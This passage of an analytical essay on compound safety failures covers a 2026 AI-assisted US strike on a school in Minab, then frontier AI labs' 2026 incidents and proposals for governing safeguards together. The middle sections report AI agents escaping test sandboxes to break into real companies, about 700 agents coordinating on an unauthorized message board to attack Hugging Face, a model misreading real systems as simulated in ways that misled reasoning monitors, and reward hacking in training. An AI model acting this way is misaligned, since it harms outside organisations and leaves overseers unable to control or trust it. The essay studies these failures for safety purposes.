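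These accounts are more compatible than they sound. People created the false label and failed to correct it years before Maven became central to American operations. AI could still have made the label more dangerous by quickly putting the site on a list of recommended targets and giving staff a reason not to check it again. Albergotti's point about an internet search applies only if somebody had asked Maven to search for schools, and there is no sign that anybody did. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request such features and so don't get them.

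The military has made the same kind of error without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list in 2026, so planners working by hand might well have chosen the Minab site too. But they would have taken longer, and might have reached fewer targets on the first day or noticed more errors.

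The public does not know how Maven ranked the site, whether Claude processed any information about it, or how many minutes a person spent on it before approving the strike. The time spent matters most for judging whether AI weakened the human checks, and the Pentagon could probably disclose it without revealing much about its methods.

### A note in the wrong system

The families in Minab did not know that their school was on a target list, so they could not challenge the decision. Only people inside the American government could, and one of them partly did. As early as 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged remarks about it, but in a system not connected to the main database for choosing targets.

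An alert showed only that a record was old, as were many records that were still correct. The analyst's note gave a reason to think that this record was wrong. A commander in a hurry might reasonably accept some risk from an old record, but would have much less excuse for accepting one that an analyst had questioned. Anyone who saw only the alert couldn't tell which kind of record this was.

Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July that the military had continued to revalidate the school as a target after the analyst raised concerns. He asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a doubtful target and what must happen to the target afterward. If there was no such procedure, contestability had been missing since at least 2019 and did not erode before the strike. If there was one, it matters whether the analyst knew about it. The analyst may have meant the remarks as an observation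 for colleagues, not as an objection that somebody had to answer.

### Who approved the target

People, not Maven, approved the strike at Minab, but no public finding identifies who they were or who was responsible for keeping the target's record up to date. Proposed targets pass through a sequence the military calls the "kill chain", which has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The New York Times noted that many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data, an example of the problem of many hands. Something similar happened in 1999, when military planners assumed that the intelligence agency had verified the site in Belgrade.

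The approvals may have become easier to get. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told ProPublica that Trump and his aides had lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Hegseth also fired the military's top lawyers a month after taking office. It isn't clear that either change affected the Minab target, which officers probably chose from a list the military had been building for decades.

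Nobody has publicly answered for the strike. When reporters asked in June whether he would hold anyone accountable, Trump replied that mistakes happen in war. Centcom, whose forces carried out the attack, received the general's report in April and kept it. An official told Cohen that the failures went back years, involved several layers and needed more examination. That is plausible, and Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has promised Congress transparency, but in the meantime Centcom controls the evidence in an investigation of itself.

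In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence," but did not identify an individual responsible. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights," according to Zee News. On November 10 the House of Representatives blocked a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited the strike and the cuts to the civilian-harm office, as The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) reports. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, may try again.

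### Which safeguards had been adequate

The evidence that these safeguards were adequate at first is mixed. Human Rights Watch (2026), which wants prosecutions over the strike, credits American forces with improving their targeting in recent years by relying on several intelligence sources, consulting teams about the civilian environment and confirming that a target was military before approving it. But after the Belgrade bombing, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin." If that weakness lasted for 27 years, the upkeep of target records was probably never adequate for a war that began with more than 1,000 targets in a day.

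The civilian-harm program was promising but young. A defense official told The Intercept (2026) that the center was just "hitting its stride" in late 2024, months before the cuts. It had not yet repaired the no-strike list, and nobody had tested its teams in a campaign as large as the one against Iran.

| Safeguard | Before 2025 | By the day of the strike | Whether someone chose the change |
|---|---|---|---|
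| Verification | Improving, but dependent on poorly maintained records | Commanders set aside warnings to recheck | Yes, though nobody chose to let the record age |
| Monitoring | New and still growing | Most staff gone, and none reviewed the site | Yes |
| Competence bound | No known limit on old records | Heavier use of Maven, with staff expecting it to catch errors | Leaders chose the wider use, but apparently not the false expectation |
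| Contestability | The 2019 note did not reach the targeting database | No known change | No |
| Accountability gate | People approved targets in several stages | Less time for review, and reportedly lower approval levels | Yes |

### How far the four conditions apply

On a strict reading, verification and monitoring are the only safeguards with reasonably good evidence that they were adequate at first and later weakened. Verification qualifies only if we separate the practice of checking targets, which had improved, from the database it relied on, which had long been weak. The accountability gate may also have weakened, but too little is known about how it worked before. The missing competence bound and the stranded note look more like design flaws than safeguards that weakened, though heavier use of Maven made the missing bound more dangerous.

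The evidence that the failures were linked is better. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first day left less time for checking, encouraged commanders to set warnings aside and made Maven's speed more valuable. The safeguards also partly depended on each other, because staff who thought Maven would catch stale data had less reason to look for it. The isolated note had an older, separate cause.

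Bad luck could still have contributed. With more than 1,000 targets in a day, a process that wrongly approved only one in 1,000 would have had about a 63% chance of at least one wrongly approved strike. The school's destruction is therefore weak evidence of how bad the process was. An Associated Press analysis of satellite images is more useful, because it found that other targets hit that day also had visible signs of civilian use. It would be more useful still to know how many first-day targets had outdated records, and how many of those records were wrong.

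The fourth condition, that nobody with the power to act assessed the joint state and accepted it, holds only in part. The cuts were a deliberate policy, and Hegseth was their best-known author. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the civilian-protection center. Yet Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found that meetings had stopped, staff had left and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the program's future. A year later, a spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions were still pending and that the department remained committed to minimizing civilian harm. The Pentagon had therefore carried out much of the policy without the formal decision that might have forced somebody to assess what protection would remain.

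The commanders who set aside the warnings also chose to accept the risk of using old records. Whether they accepted any further risk depends on what they believed about the other safeguards. They might have assumed that somebody had looked for civilians or that Maven had found no problem.

This excuse is weaker for Centcom than it would be for the benefits agency's five managers, who worked in separate offices. Centcom had lost most of its civilian-harm team, its staff were relying on Maven, and its officers were responsible for checking the DIA's data. Cooper had answered questions about the cuts at a Senate hearing in the summer of 2025 and said he was committed to making the program's ideas "part of our culture." Centcom apparently lacked the 2019 note, but it had most of the other information and a duty to verify its targets. No public evidence shows that anyone there put the information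 together. If nobody did, Centcom was negligent about the combined risk, but if somebody did and went ahead anyway, the strike was a gamble rather than a compound safety failure.

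## Whether safeguards at frontier AI developers are weakening together

The Pentagon still holds the evidence about Minab, but the companies that build the most advanced AI have published a good deal about their own failures in 2026. These reports help test Barkett and colleagues' claim that these companies may be drifting toward disaster as NASA and Boeing once did.

Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms that they say appeared singly in earlier disasters but operate all at once in AI companies. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who urge caution have to prove that something is dangerous. False assurance from past success leads companies to treat each release without an incident as a reason to make the next one. Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because large organizations divide up their work and report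 in stages. Outside overseers lose their independence.

The contrast with earlier disasters is doubtful even on the evidence given for it. That evidence includes both schedule pressure and misplaced confidence before the *Challenger* accident, and both competition and weak oversight at Boeing. Several mechanisms may normally be present at once before a disaster, and perhaps also in organizations that never have one.

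Their evidence about AI companies is also weak in places. Three of the four works they cite for the shifted burden of proof date from 2018 or earlier, too old to show how today's companies make decisions. Pressure also doesn't prove that a safeguard has weakened, since a company in a hurry might still check its work well. The incidents of 2026 provide more direct evidence.

### Tests that reached real organizations

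Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computers to learn what protections it needs. They usually give it a fictional target inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and turn off the filters that stop customers from using it for hacking. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta entered the systems of real organizations during these tests.

Many of these cases involved Irregular, a firm that builds and runs tests for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three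 companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google's model entered three companies' systems in May during an Irregular exercise. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that Meta also disclosed a case, which Meta said involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

The largest incident was a break-in at Hugging Face that came from OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents that were supposed to work separately had set up an unauthorized message board to share what they found. OpenAI invited three investigators, two from METR, an independent AI evaluation organization, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about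 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

| Safeguard | Anthropic's four incidents | OpenAI's Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the test | Somebody left internet access open by mistake | Models got around restrictions that OpenAI had tested |
| Monitoring | Mostly automated review of a sample of transcripts afterward | Monitors that read the models' reasoning did not cover these tests |
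| Limits on what the model may do | Prompts did not say which systems were off limits | The instructions and automatic reviews used in OpenAI's products were absent |
| The model's own caution | Of the three models studied closely, one stopped after concluding that its target was real | Some agents refused, but most of those on the board joined in |
| Human response | Nobody noticed for up to seven months | Staff saw warning signs in May and June, and testing continued |

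### One assumption behind several gaps

Irregular's mistake was a common-cause failure across companies. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* attributes the cases at Google, Anthropic and Meta, and a separate one at OpenAI, to the same flaws in Irregular's sandboxes. The Hugging Face incident had a different cause. An outside tester gives a developer a second check on its models, but developers that hire the same tester are all exposed to its mistakes.

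Within each company, the other gaps depended on the assumption that the sandbox would hold. Anthropic said in July that running a model without its usual filters "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." Constant monitoring and precise limits also seem less necessary if the model can't reach anything real. Each omission could therefore look reasonable, like the five managers' changes at the benefits agency. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on that single layer, the sandbox.

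The missing limits also made the models less cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI found an even larger effect in a test it built after its incident, where models were over 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT.

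These gaps mostly don't meet the second condition for a compound safety failure, that the safeguards weakened over time. The companies had these protections in their products but had never fully extended them to tests. It also isn't clear that Irregular's sandboxes were ever properly sealed before the incidents.

OpenAI's sandbox is a better example of erosion. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, which earlier models might not have been able to do. A sandbox that holds a weak model can fail to hold a stronger one even if nobody changes the sandbox. AI developers raise the standard their sandboxes have to meet by making their models more capable, whereas at Fukushima neither the sea wall nor the sea had changed.

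### When a monitor believes the model

During its incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic at first took these statements largely at face value, but after closer study it concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Anthropic then checked which of its protections would have caught the incidents. One set of monitors reads a model's reasoning and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because they relied on the model's faulty reasoning that no real systems were at risk. The same error undermined both the model's own caution and the monitors meant to catch lapses in that caution. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic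 studied closely. Judging by this small sample, the filters depend less on the model's caution than the monitors do.

Checks of this kind make safeguards look more effective than they are, because the company already knows what to look for. OpenAI similarly reported that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had used the incident to improve how well its monitors recognize such behavior. The result therefore doesn't show that the monitors it had in early July would have done as well.

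### Warnings that did not travel

OpenAI's records provide the best evidence of structural secrecy. The internal team that noticed forbidden internet access in late May also saw an agent using the message board. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and identified the board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on-call staff then advised that the test run did not have to stop.

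The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. Responders found signs of a serious compromise, took the affected service offline and made repairs, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents rebuilt the board the next day, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had received at least two useful warnings, but neither reached the people deciding whether testing was safe.

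The records contain less information about production pressure. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. The staff may have worried about delaying the research or thought that strange behavior was normal in a test of hacking ability.

OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, and responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas Barkett and colleagues say competition does the opposite. The rule will be hard to keep if most alarms turn out to be false, because pausing will seem like a waste of time.

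### Checks on training that fell behind

The clearest case of erosion in these documents comes from Anthropic's training. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks in artificial environments and receives a reward when it succeeds. If an environment has a flaw, the model can learn to earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, Anthropic built tools to monitor for this. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers also dismissed some flagged environments as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

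In the same period, Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because doing so could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. A training mistake like this could therefore make monitors that read the model's reasoning less effective months later.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, to see what unchecked reward hacking might do. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside organizations and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave nearly as badly. This is good evidence that poor verification during training can weaken a model's caution later.

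It is less certain whether training in flawed environments contributed to the real incidents. Anthropic picked the 80 environments for their flaws, whereas a review in April flagged somewhat over 10% of the environments in its real training mix. In August the company suspected that flawed environments were partly responsible. In September it reported that it had found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and that such reasoning had not become more common during training. OpenAI, however, saw both complex cheating and unauthorized communication between agents become more frequent during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity.

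Anthropic also repaired some of the damage before the incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

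These steps were expensive, which is evidence that the companies don't always put speed first. NASA, by comparison, kept flying while it studied its damaged O-rings. But the steps show only that the companies can repair safeguards, not that they can do so as fast as pressure weakens them. Anthropic acknowledged in August that some flawed environments were still getting past its checks.

### Tests that a model recognizes

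Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. The usual worry is that a model will behave well in a test and worse in real use. In Anthropic's incidents, what the models wrote suggests that they instead treated real systems as part of a test and treated attacks on them as permissible. In both cases the model's behavior depends on what situation it infers it is in, so test results can be misleading about how it will behave elsewhere.

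This makes apparent progress hard to interpret. When Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be safer than Mythos 5 in the real world, or they might be just as dangerous whenever they mistake the real world for a simulation.

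The 80% figure also helps to explain why Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning. Mythos 5 behaved this way most of the time in the right circumstances, but Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that contained mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. In the first review, six of 141,006 test runs had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, which makes the behavior look too rare for any ordinary audit to find. Running the old tests more often would probably have revealed little.

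Developers also have to replace tests that have become too easy. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it reveals little about new abilities. But harder tests may provoke cheating unless the developer first confirms that every task has a solution. In OpenAI's incident, the agents were working on a benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for ways to cheat.

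Even careful outside reviewers rely partly on the absence of known incidents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In January, however, an early version of the model had broken into real systems during a test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in happened before release and with the usual filters off. But the number of known incidents also depends on how hard people have looked for them.

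### AI that does the work and the checking

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. This could weaken several safeguards together, because the same staff have to verify more work, monitor more agents and decide which tasks the agents may do alone. By early April, Anthropic had concluded that traditional ways of controlling access and monitoring activity were no longer adequate for its internal use of agents. OpenAI warns in its technical report that security gaps can come from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks." When AI speeds up such changes, staff have less time to notice how they combine.

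Neither company gives a miss rate for the people who review AI-written code, so outsiders can't tell whether that review has got worse. Anthropic has added automated review of changes to its infrastructure and put limits on its most autonomous agents. These measures may more than make up for any loss of human attention, or the automated review may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which is about another developer, Google DeepMind, lists organizational drift caused by over-reliance on AI as a route to severe harm.

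Investigators depend on AI too. In its wider search for break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which were too many for a human team to read. It found no further cases as serious as the first four. The outside investigators at OpenAI relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, the model's summary failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators found no sign that the model had done this on purpose, but a model that reasons like the agents it reviews is a poor second safeguard.

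### Who can object

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the dates of policy changes and rival product releases with the public statements of researchers who resigned, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. This would be worth doing, but it would miss objections that succeeded, because a researcher who persuades managers to delay a model has no reason to resign. It would also miss employees who objected in public without leaving. According to Anthropic, many of its staff and some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development.

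Outside evaluators have gained access to frontier AI developers in 2026, but the companies heavily influence the terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. Unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove private information from it or withdraw without the public knowing. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgment, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

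Wijk and colleagues had six days on site for their investigation at OpenAI and mainly studied the week of July 7 to 13. Their scope excluded the company's own response, and OpenAI could remove private information from their account. They took no payment. Anthropic's agreement with METR over Anthropic's own incidents is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

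Barkett and colleagues call the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of their four mechanisms. But they also describe AI governance as embryonic, so oversight could be weak without having eroded. At Boeing, by contrast, the regulator handed the company work that it had once done itself. The three arrangements with METR differ too much to establish a trend, but nothing in them suggests that access is shrinking.

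For one kind of danger, METR's report came close to assessing the joint state of each company's safeguards. METR looked at each company as a whole and examined whether its internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down, and it expected this to change substantially within months. Each company received a private report, so its leaders had this assessment before the Hugging Face incident and, unlike METR, had the power to act on it.

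### Rules that companies rewrite themselves

The leading developers can rewrite their own policies on what they will do before training or releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and meets other conditions.

In February 2026 Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version drops the firm promise to pause alone, and separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful rivals went ahead might not make the world safer. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

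Under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, Anthropic's rewrite looks partly like erosion, because the company weakened its promise partly in response to competition, and partly like learning, because the risk reports give outsiders more to examine. One revision can't settle the question, and Barkett and colleagues have not yet done the systematic comparison of policies that they recommend.

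Both companies changed their policies deliberately. Each published its new policy, and critics could object to it, much as they did to the proposal to abolish the Chemical Safety Board. If Anthropic was wrong to weaken its promise, its leaders are responsible. The backlog of unvetted training environments is different, because nobody announced a plan to let verification fall behind.

But an announced change can still be part of a combination that nobody has assessed. Anthropic loosened its promise in February. By spring its vetting was under strain, its monitoring had fallen behind its use of agents, and a break-in had happened that nobody had discovered. The published accounts do not show whether anyone asked if the new policy was still safe with the other safeguards weakened. The April freeze suggests that leaders soon understood part of the problem, though they could not have taken the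 break-in into account.

### How much openness counts for

One company's disclosure helped others find their own failures. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face incident on July 21, a day after discovering the connection. It placed the review under its board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement prompted Anthropic to start checking its own tests on July 23, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Irregular then told the other affected developers. Routine monitoring had not revealed any of these break-ins, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed them either.

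Anthropic also publicly corrected its account of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it withdrew that judgment and said they involved serious misalignment, meaning behavior contrary to what the developer intended. A company concerned only with its reputation would probably have kept the milder account.

Google was less forthcoming. It learned of its model's break-ins in late July but confirmed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. According to Rediff, Google thought the break-ins did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it discovered its mistake. Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few AI developers with no such lapse on record. Anyone who ranked the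 companies by their disclosures in August would have placed Google higher because it had not disclosed the break-ins.

A count of incidents is a poor measure of change in safety. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A higher count next year could mean that models have become less safe or that companies have become more honest about reporting incidents.

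Disclosing a problem does not fix it, either. When developers release a model, they publish a system card describing its abilities and faults. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier cards. This is uncomfortably similar to what happened at NASA, where engineers also documented the damage and accepted it flight after flight. Unlike NASA, though, Anthropic had evidence of improvement, since biased reasoning had generally become less common in its newer models, apart from Mythos 5.

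Leaders' calls for restraint are also ambiguous evidence. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. These leaders clearly know about the danger, and Barkett and colleagues concede that NASA and Boeing could not have said the same at a comparable stage. But an executive who asks everyone to slow down together is also admitting that competition makes it hard to slow down alone, which supports the claim about production pressure.

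### Measurements that do not exist yet

The evidence so far shows that several safeguards at these companies were weak in the same months and that some of the weaknesses were connected. It shows real decline in only a few places, chiefly Anthropic's vetting of training environments, which the company had started to repair before the public knew of the problem. Establishing that safeguards are weakening together would require measuring the same ones repeatedly. Each company could plant known flaws in its training environments and code every quarter and record how many its reviewers catch. It could also give each new model the same test of evaluation awareness, and time how long a serious warning takes to reach someone who can stop the work.

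METR could supply one comparison sooner. It tentatively planned to repeat its four-company review in late 2026, less than a year after the first. The results would be comparable only if METR asked the same questions and all four companies took part again. Under the first round's rules, any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

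## Ways to keep safeguards from weakening together

A second METR review would protect people only if someone at each company had to consider the result and could stop work because of it. The benefits agency has the same need, because each of its five managers knows only one safeguard. The most direct remedy is to require one person or body to assess all the safeguards together, and to give them the power to stop the system.

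### An owner for the joint state

The agency could appoint a safety officer who keeps a current list of the five miss rates, works out their combined effect, and hears about every change before it is made. If the expected number of accidents rises above the agency's limit, she can suspend all stop orders, so payments continue until somebody repairs the safeguards.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar role for AI companies. Before each important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the result. A supervisor with the authority to stop work would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. The supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely, but the summary would name anyone who overrode a warning. Any later review would judge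 the decision, not its outcome. Otherwise people may avoid difficult decisions to protect their records, as a surgeon might keep the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

The proposal draws on fifty older mechanisms, including the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line without punishment. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging for a company that wants to start alone, but it doesn't show how well the mechanisms worked, and people have probably forgotten many that failed.

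A single owner can also become a single point of failure. If the safety officer's list is wrong, all five managers may rely on the same mistake. The agency could reduce this danger by letting each manager halt the system too, and by having an outsider check the list. But giving more people a veto would cause more false alarms. If five people each wrongly and independently called a halt on 2% of days, the system would stop on nearly 10% of days.

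### Changes that state their assumptions

The officer can keep her list current only if managers tell her what they are changing. The agency could require anyone who changes a safeguard to write down what the change assumes about the other four. The agency's limit is one accident a century, and each of the five cost-saving changes raises one safeguard's miss rate from 10% to 25%. Here is how the rule would have applied to those changes.

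| Proposed change | What the manager assumes | What the officer's list shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts stop watching on weekends | A caseworker checks every stop order | Correct, and the other four safeguards each miss 10% | Approved, at one accident in 133 years |
| Caseworkers read only the documents the system cites | Staff decide unusual claims themselves | Correct, but monitoring now misses 25% | Rejected, at one in 53 years |
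| The system decides seasonal workers' claims | Caseworkers and analysts would notice a run of mistakes | Analysts no longer watch on weekends | Rejected, at one in 53 years |
| Claimants have two weeks to appeal | Few wrong decisions get that far | More now get past monitoring | Rejected, at one in 53 years |
| The manager signs in batches of 50 | A caseworker has checked each order | Correct, but monitoring now misses 25% | Rejected, at one in 53 years |

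The agency would have made one cut instead of five. To make a different cut, it would first have to restore weekend monitoring. It could also spread the savings across all five safeguards, since they could all weaken to 12.7% without breaking the limit. The managers would in effect be bargaining over a shared allowance that none of them knew about when they worked separately.

Earlier approvals also need rechecking. If the agency later weakened verification, the decision to drop weekend monitoring would no longer be justified. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, would have an approval lapse whenever the rule, the software or the evidence behind it changes before the agent acts.

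The form should also make managers justify the assumption that the safeguards fail independently, because just multiplying five numbers would hide the effect of a common cause. If a tenth of each safeguard's misses had a common cause, the agency would already be having about three accidents a year, and none of the changes could pass.

Since 1992, a related rule has required American chemical plants to consider the safety effects before they alter equipment or procedures. But the agency's managers already considered changes one at a time. The shared list is new, and it is still only a proposal.

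Such forms can easily become a formality. A busy manager can copy last year's assumptions, and a reviewer can add an objection after the decision so that the file looks complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a record can't change anything, putting a name on it serves no purpose. They suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is harder to fake than a count of completed forms. If no plan changed in a year, the agency would have reason to check how people were filling in the forms.

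### Gates that cannot offset one another

The officer also needs a rule for deciding when the safeguards are good enough. She might be tempted to average them. Suppose tests show that the safeguards now catch these shares of dangerous errors:

| Safeguard | Errors caught | Passes a minimum of 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 95% | Yes |
| Verification | 40% | No |
| Competence bound | 96% | Yes |
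| Contestability | 94% | Yes |
| Accountability gate | 95% | Yes |
| **Average** | **84%** | |

The safeguards' average score meets the 80% pass mark, so the system keeps running. Requiring each safeguard to score at least 70% would stop it, because verification scored below that, however well the other safeguards did.

Using an average is defensible if the five safeguards fail independently. Their joint miss rate would then be 0.00036%, lower than the original 0.001%, so the four excellent safeguards would make up for the bad one. The case for gates depends on the safeguards not being interchangeable. Some errors show up only in the claimant's original documents, which the analysts never see and the manager knows only through the caseworker's note. For those errors, verification may be the only check before an appeal, and it misses 60%.

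Zabolotnii compared two approval rules on 174 invented cases in which an AI coding agent proposed changing a file. The first allowed the change only if every required check passed, and treated an unknown result as a failure. The second added up weighted warning signs and blocked the change if the total reached a threshold. With the paper's example weights and threshold, the second rule let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked.

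But after Zabolotnii tuned the score in hindsight, it matched the gates exactly. With five warning signs worth 0.2 each and a threshold of 0.5, it takes three warnings to block an action. If the threshold is 0.2, a single warning is enough, and the score works as a set of gates. The danger therefore comes from letting good results cancel a serious warning, not from using numbers. Zabolotnii found this in one supplier's introductory example, where a message judged 85% likely to be asking for a password scored only 0.38, below the limit of 0.6.

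Gates can't catch a problem that nobody thought to check for. When an AI model from another company wrote new cases without seeing the rules, the gates and the tuned score each let through 35 of 79 faulty changes. All of these tests used synthetic cases, so they are weak evidence of how gates would work in an office.

Separate gates also miss the pattern that matters most here, in which every safeguard gets slightly worse. If the agency let each safeguard miss up to 30% of errors, five safeguards that each missed 25% would all pass. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a method for deciding whether a bank should automate a job. The method scores four kinds of risk from 0 to 1 and limits each to 0.70. A job that meets all four limits must also have a weighted average below 0.60, so four scores of 0.65 would fail. A low average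 doesn't make up for exceeding one of the four limits. The method comes from the bank Santander's research laboratory, whose experts chose the weights by consensus, and the examples are stylized. For the benefits agency, a limit on the joint miss rate would serve the same purpose with less guesswork.

Gates can do harm when they block work, and how much depends on what they block. Blocking an order to stop payments costs the agency some money, but the claimant keeps an income. If the same gates controlled new claims, a missing piece of evidence could leave someone with nothing to live on.

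### Fixed standards and planted errors

A gate works only if its limit stays fixed, so the agency should compare verification with the original 10%, not a moving baseline. It will sometimes have good reason to change that standard, such as when a new law makes claims harder. The officer could then record the old figure, the new one and the reason, and recalculate the joint miss rate. Keeping the standard fixed has few drawbacks other than the false alarms it would cause once outdated.

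Getting the current figure is harder. The most direct way is to plant known errors. Suppose the agency adds 50 wrong stop orders to the caseworkers' files and investigates if they miss ten or more. This test would trigger an investigation only about 2% of the time if caseworkers still missed 10% of wrong orders, and 96% of the time if they now missed 30%. It would catch a rise to 15% only about 20% of the time, so the agency would need more planted errors or repeated tests to detect a slow decline early.

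The files should also include correct decisions, because a caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect score for catching errors. The planted errors must resemble the ones that get through in real life. If staff invent them from mistakes they already know about, the test will overstate how well caseworkers catch errors.

According to Gan and Gan, detection tests can also reveal automation bias and unnoticed failures of an automated checker. Caseworkers could judge similar files with and without the checker's verdict. If they missed more errors when the checker had wrongly approved a file than when they had no verdict, they would be deferring to the checker.

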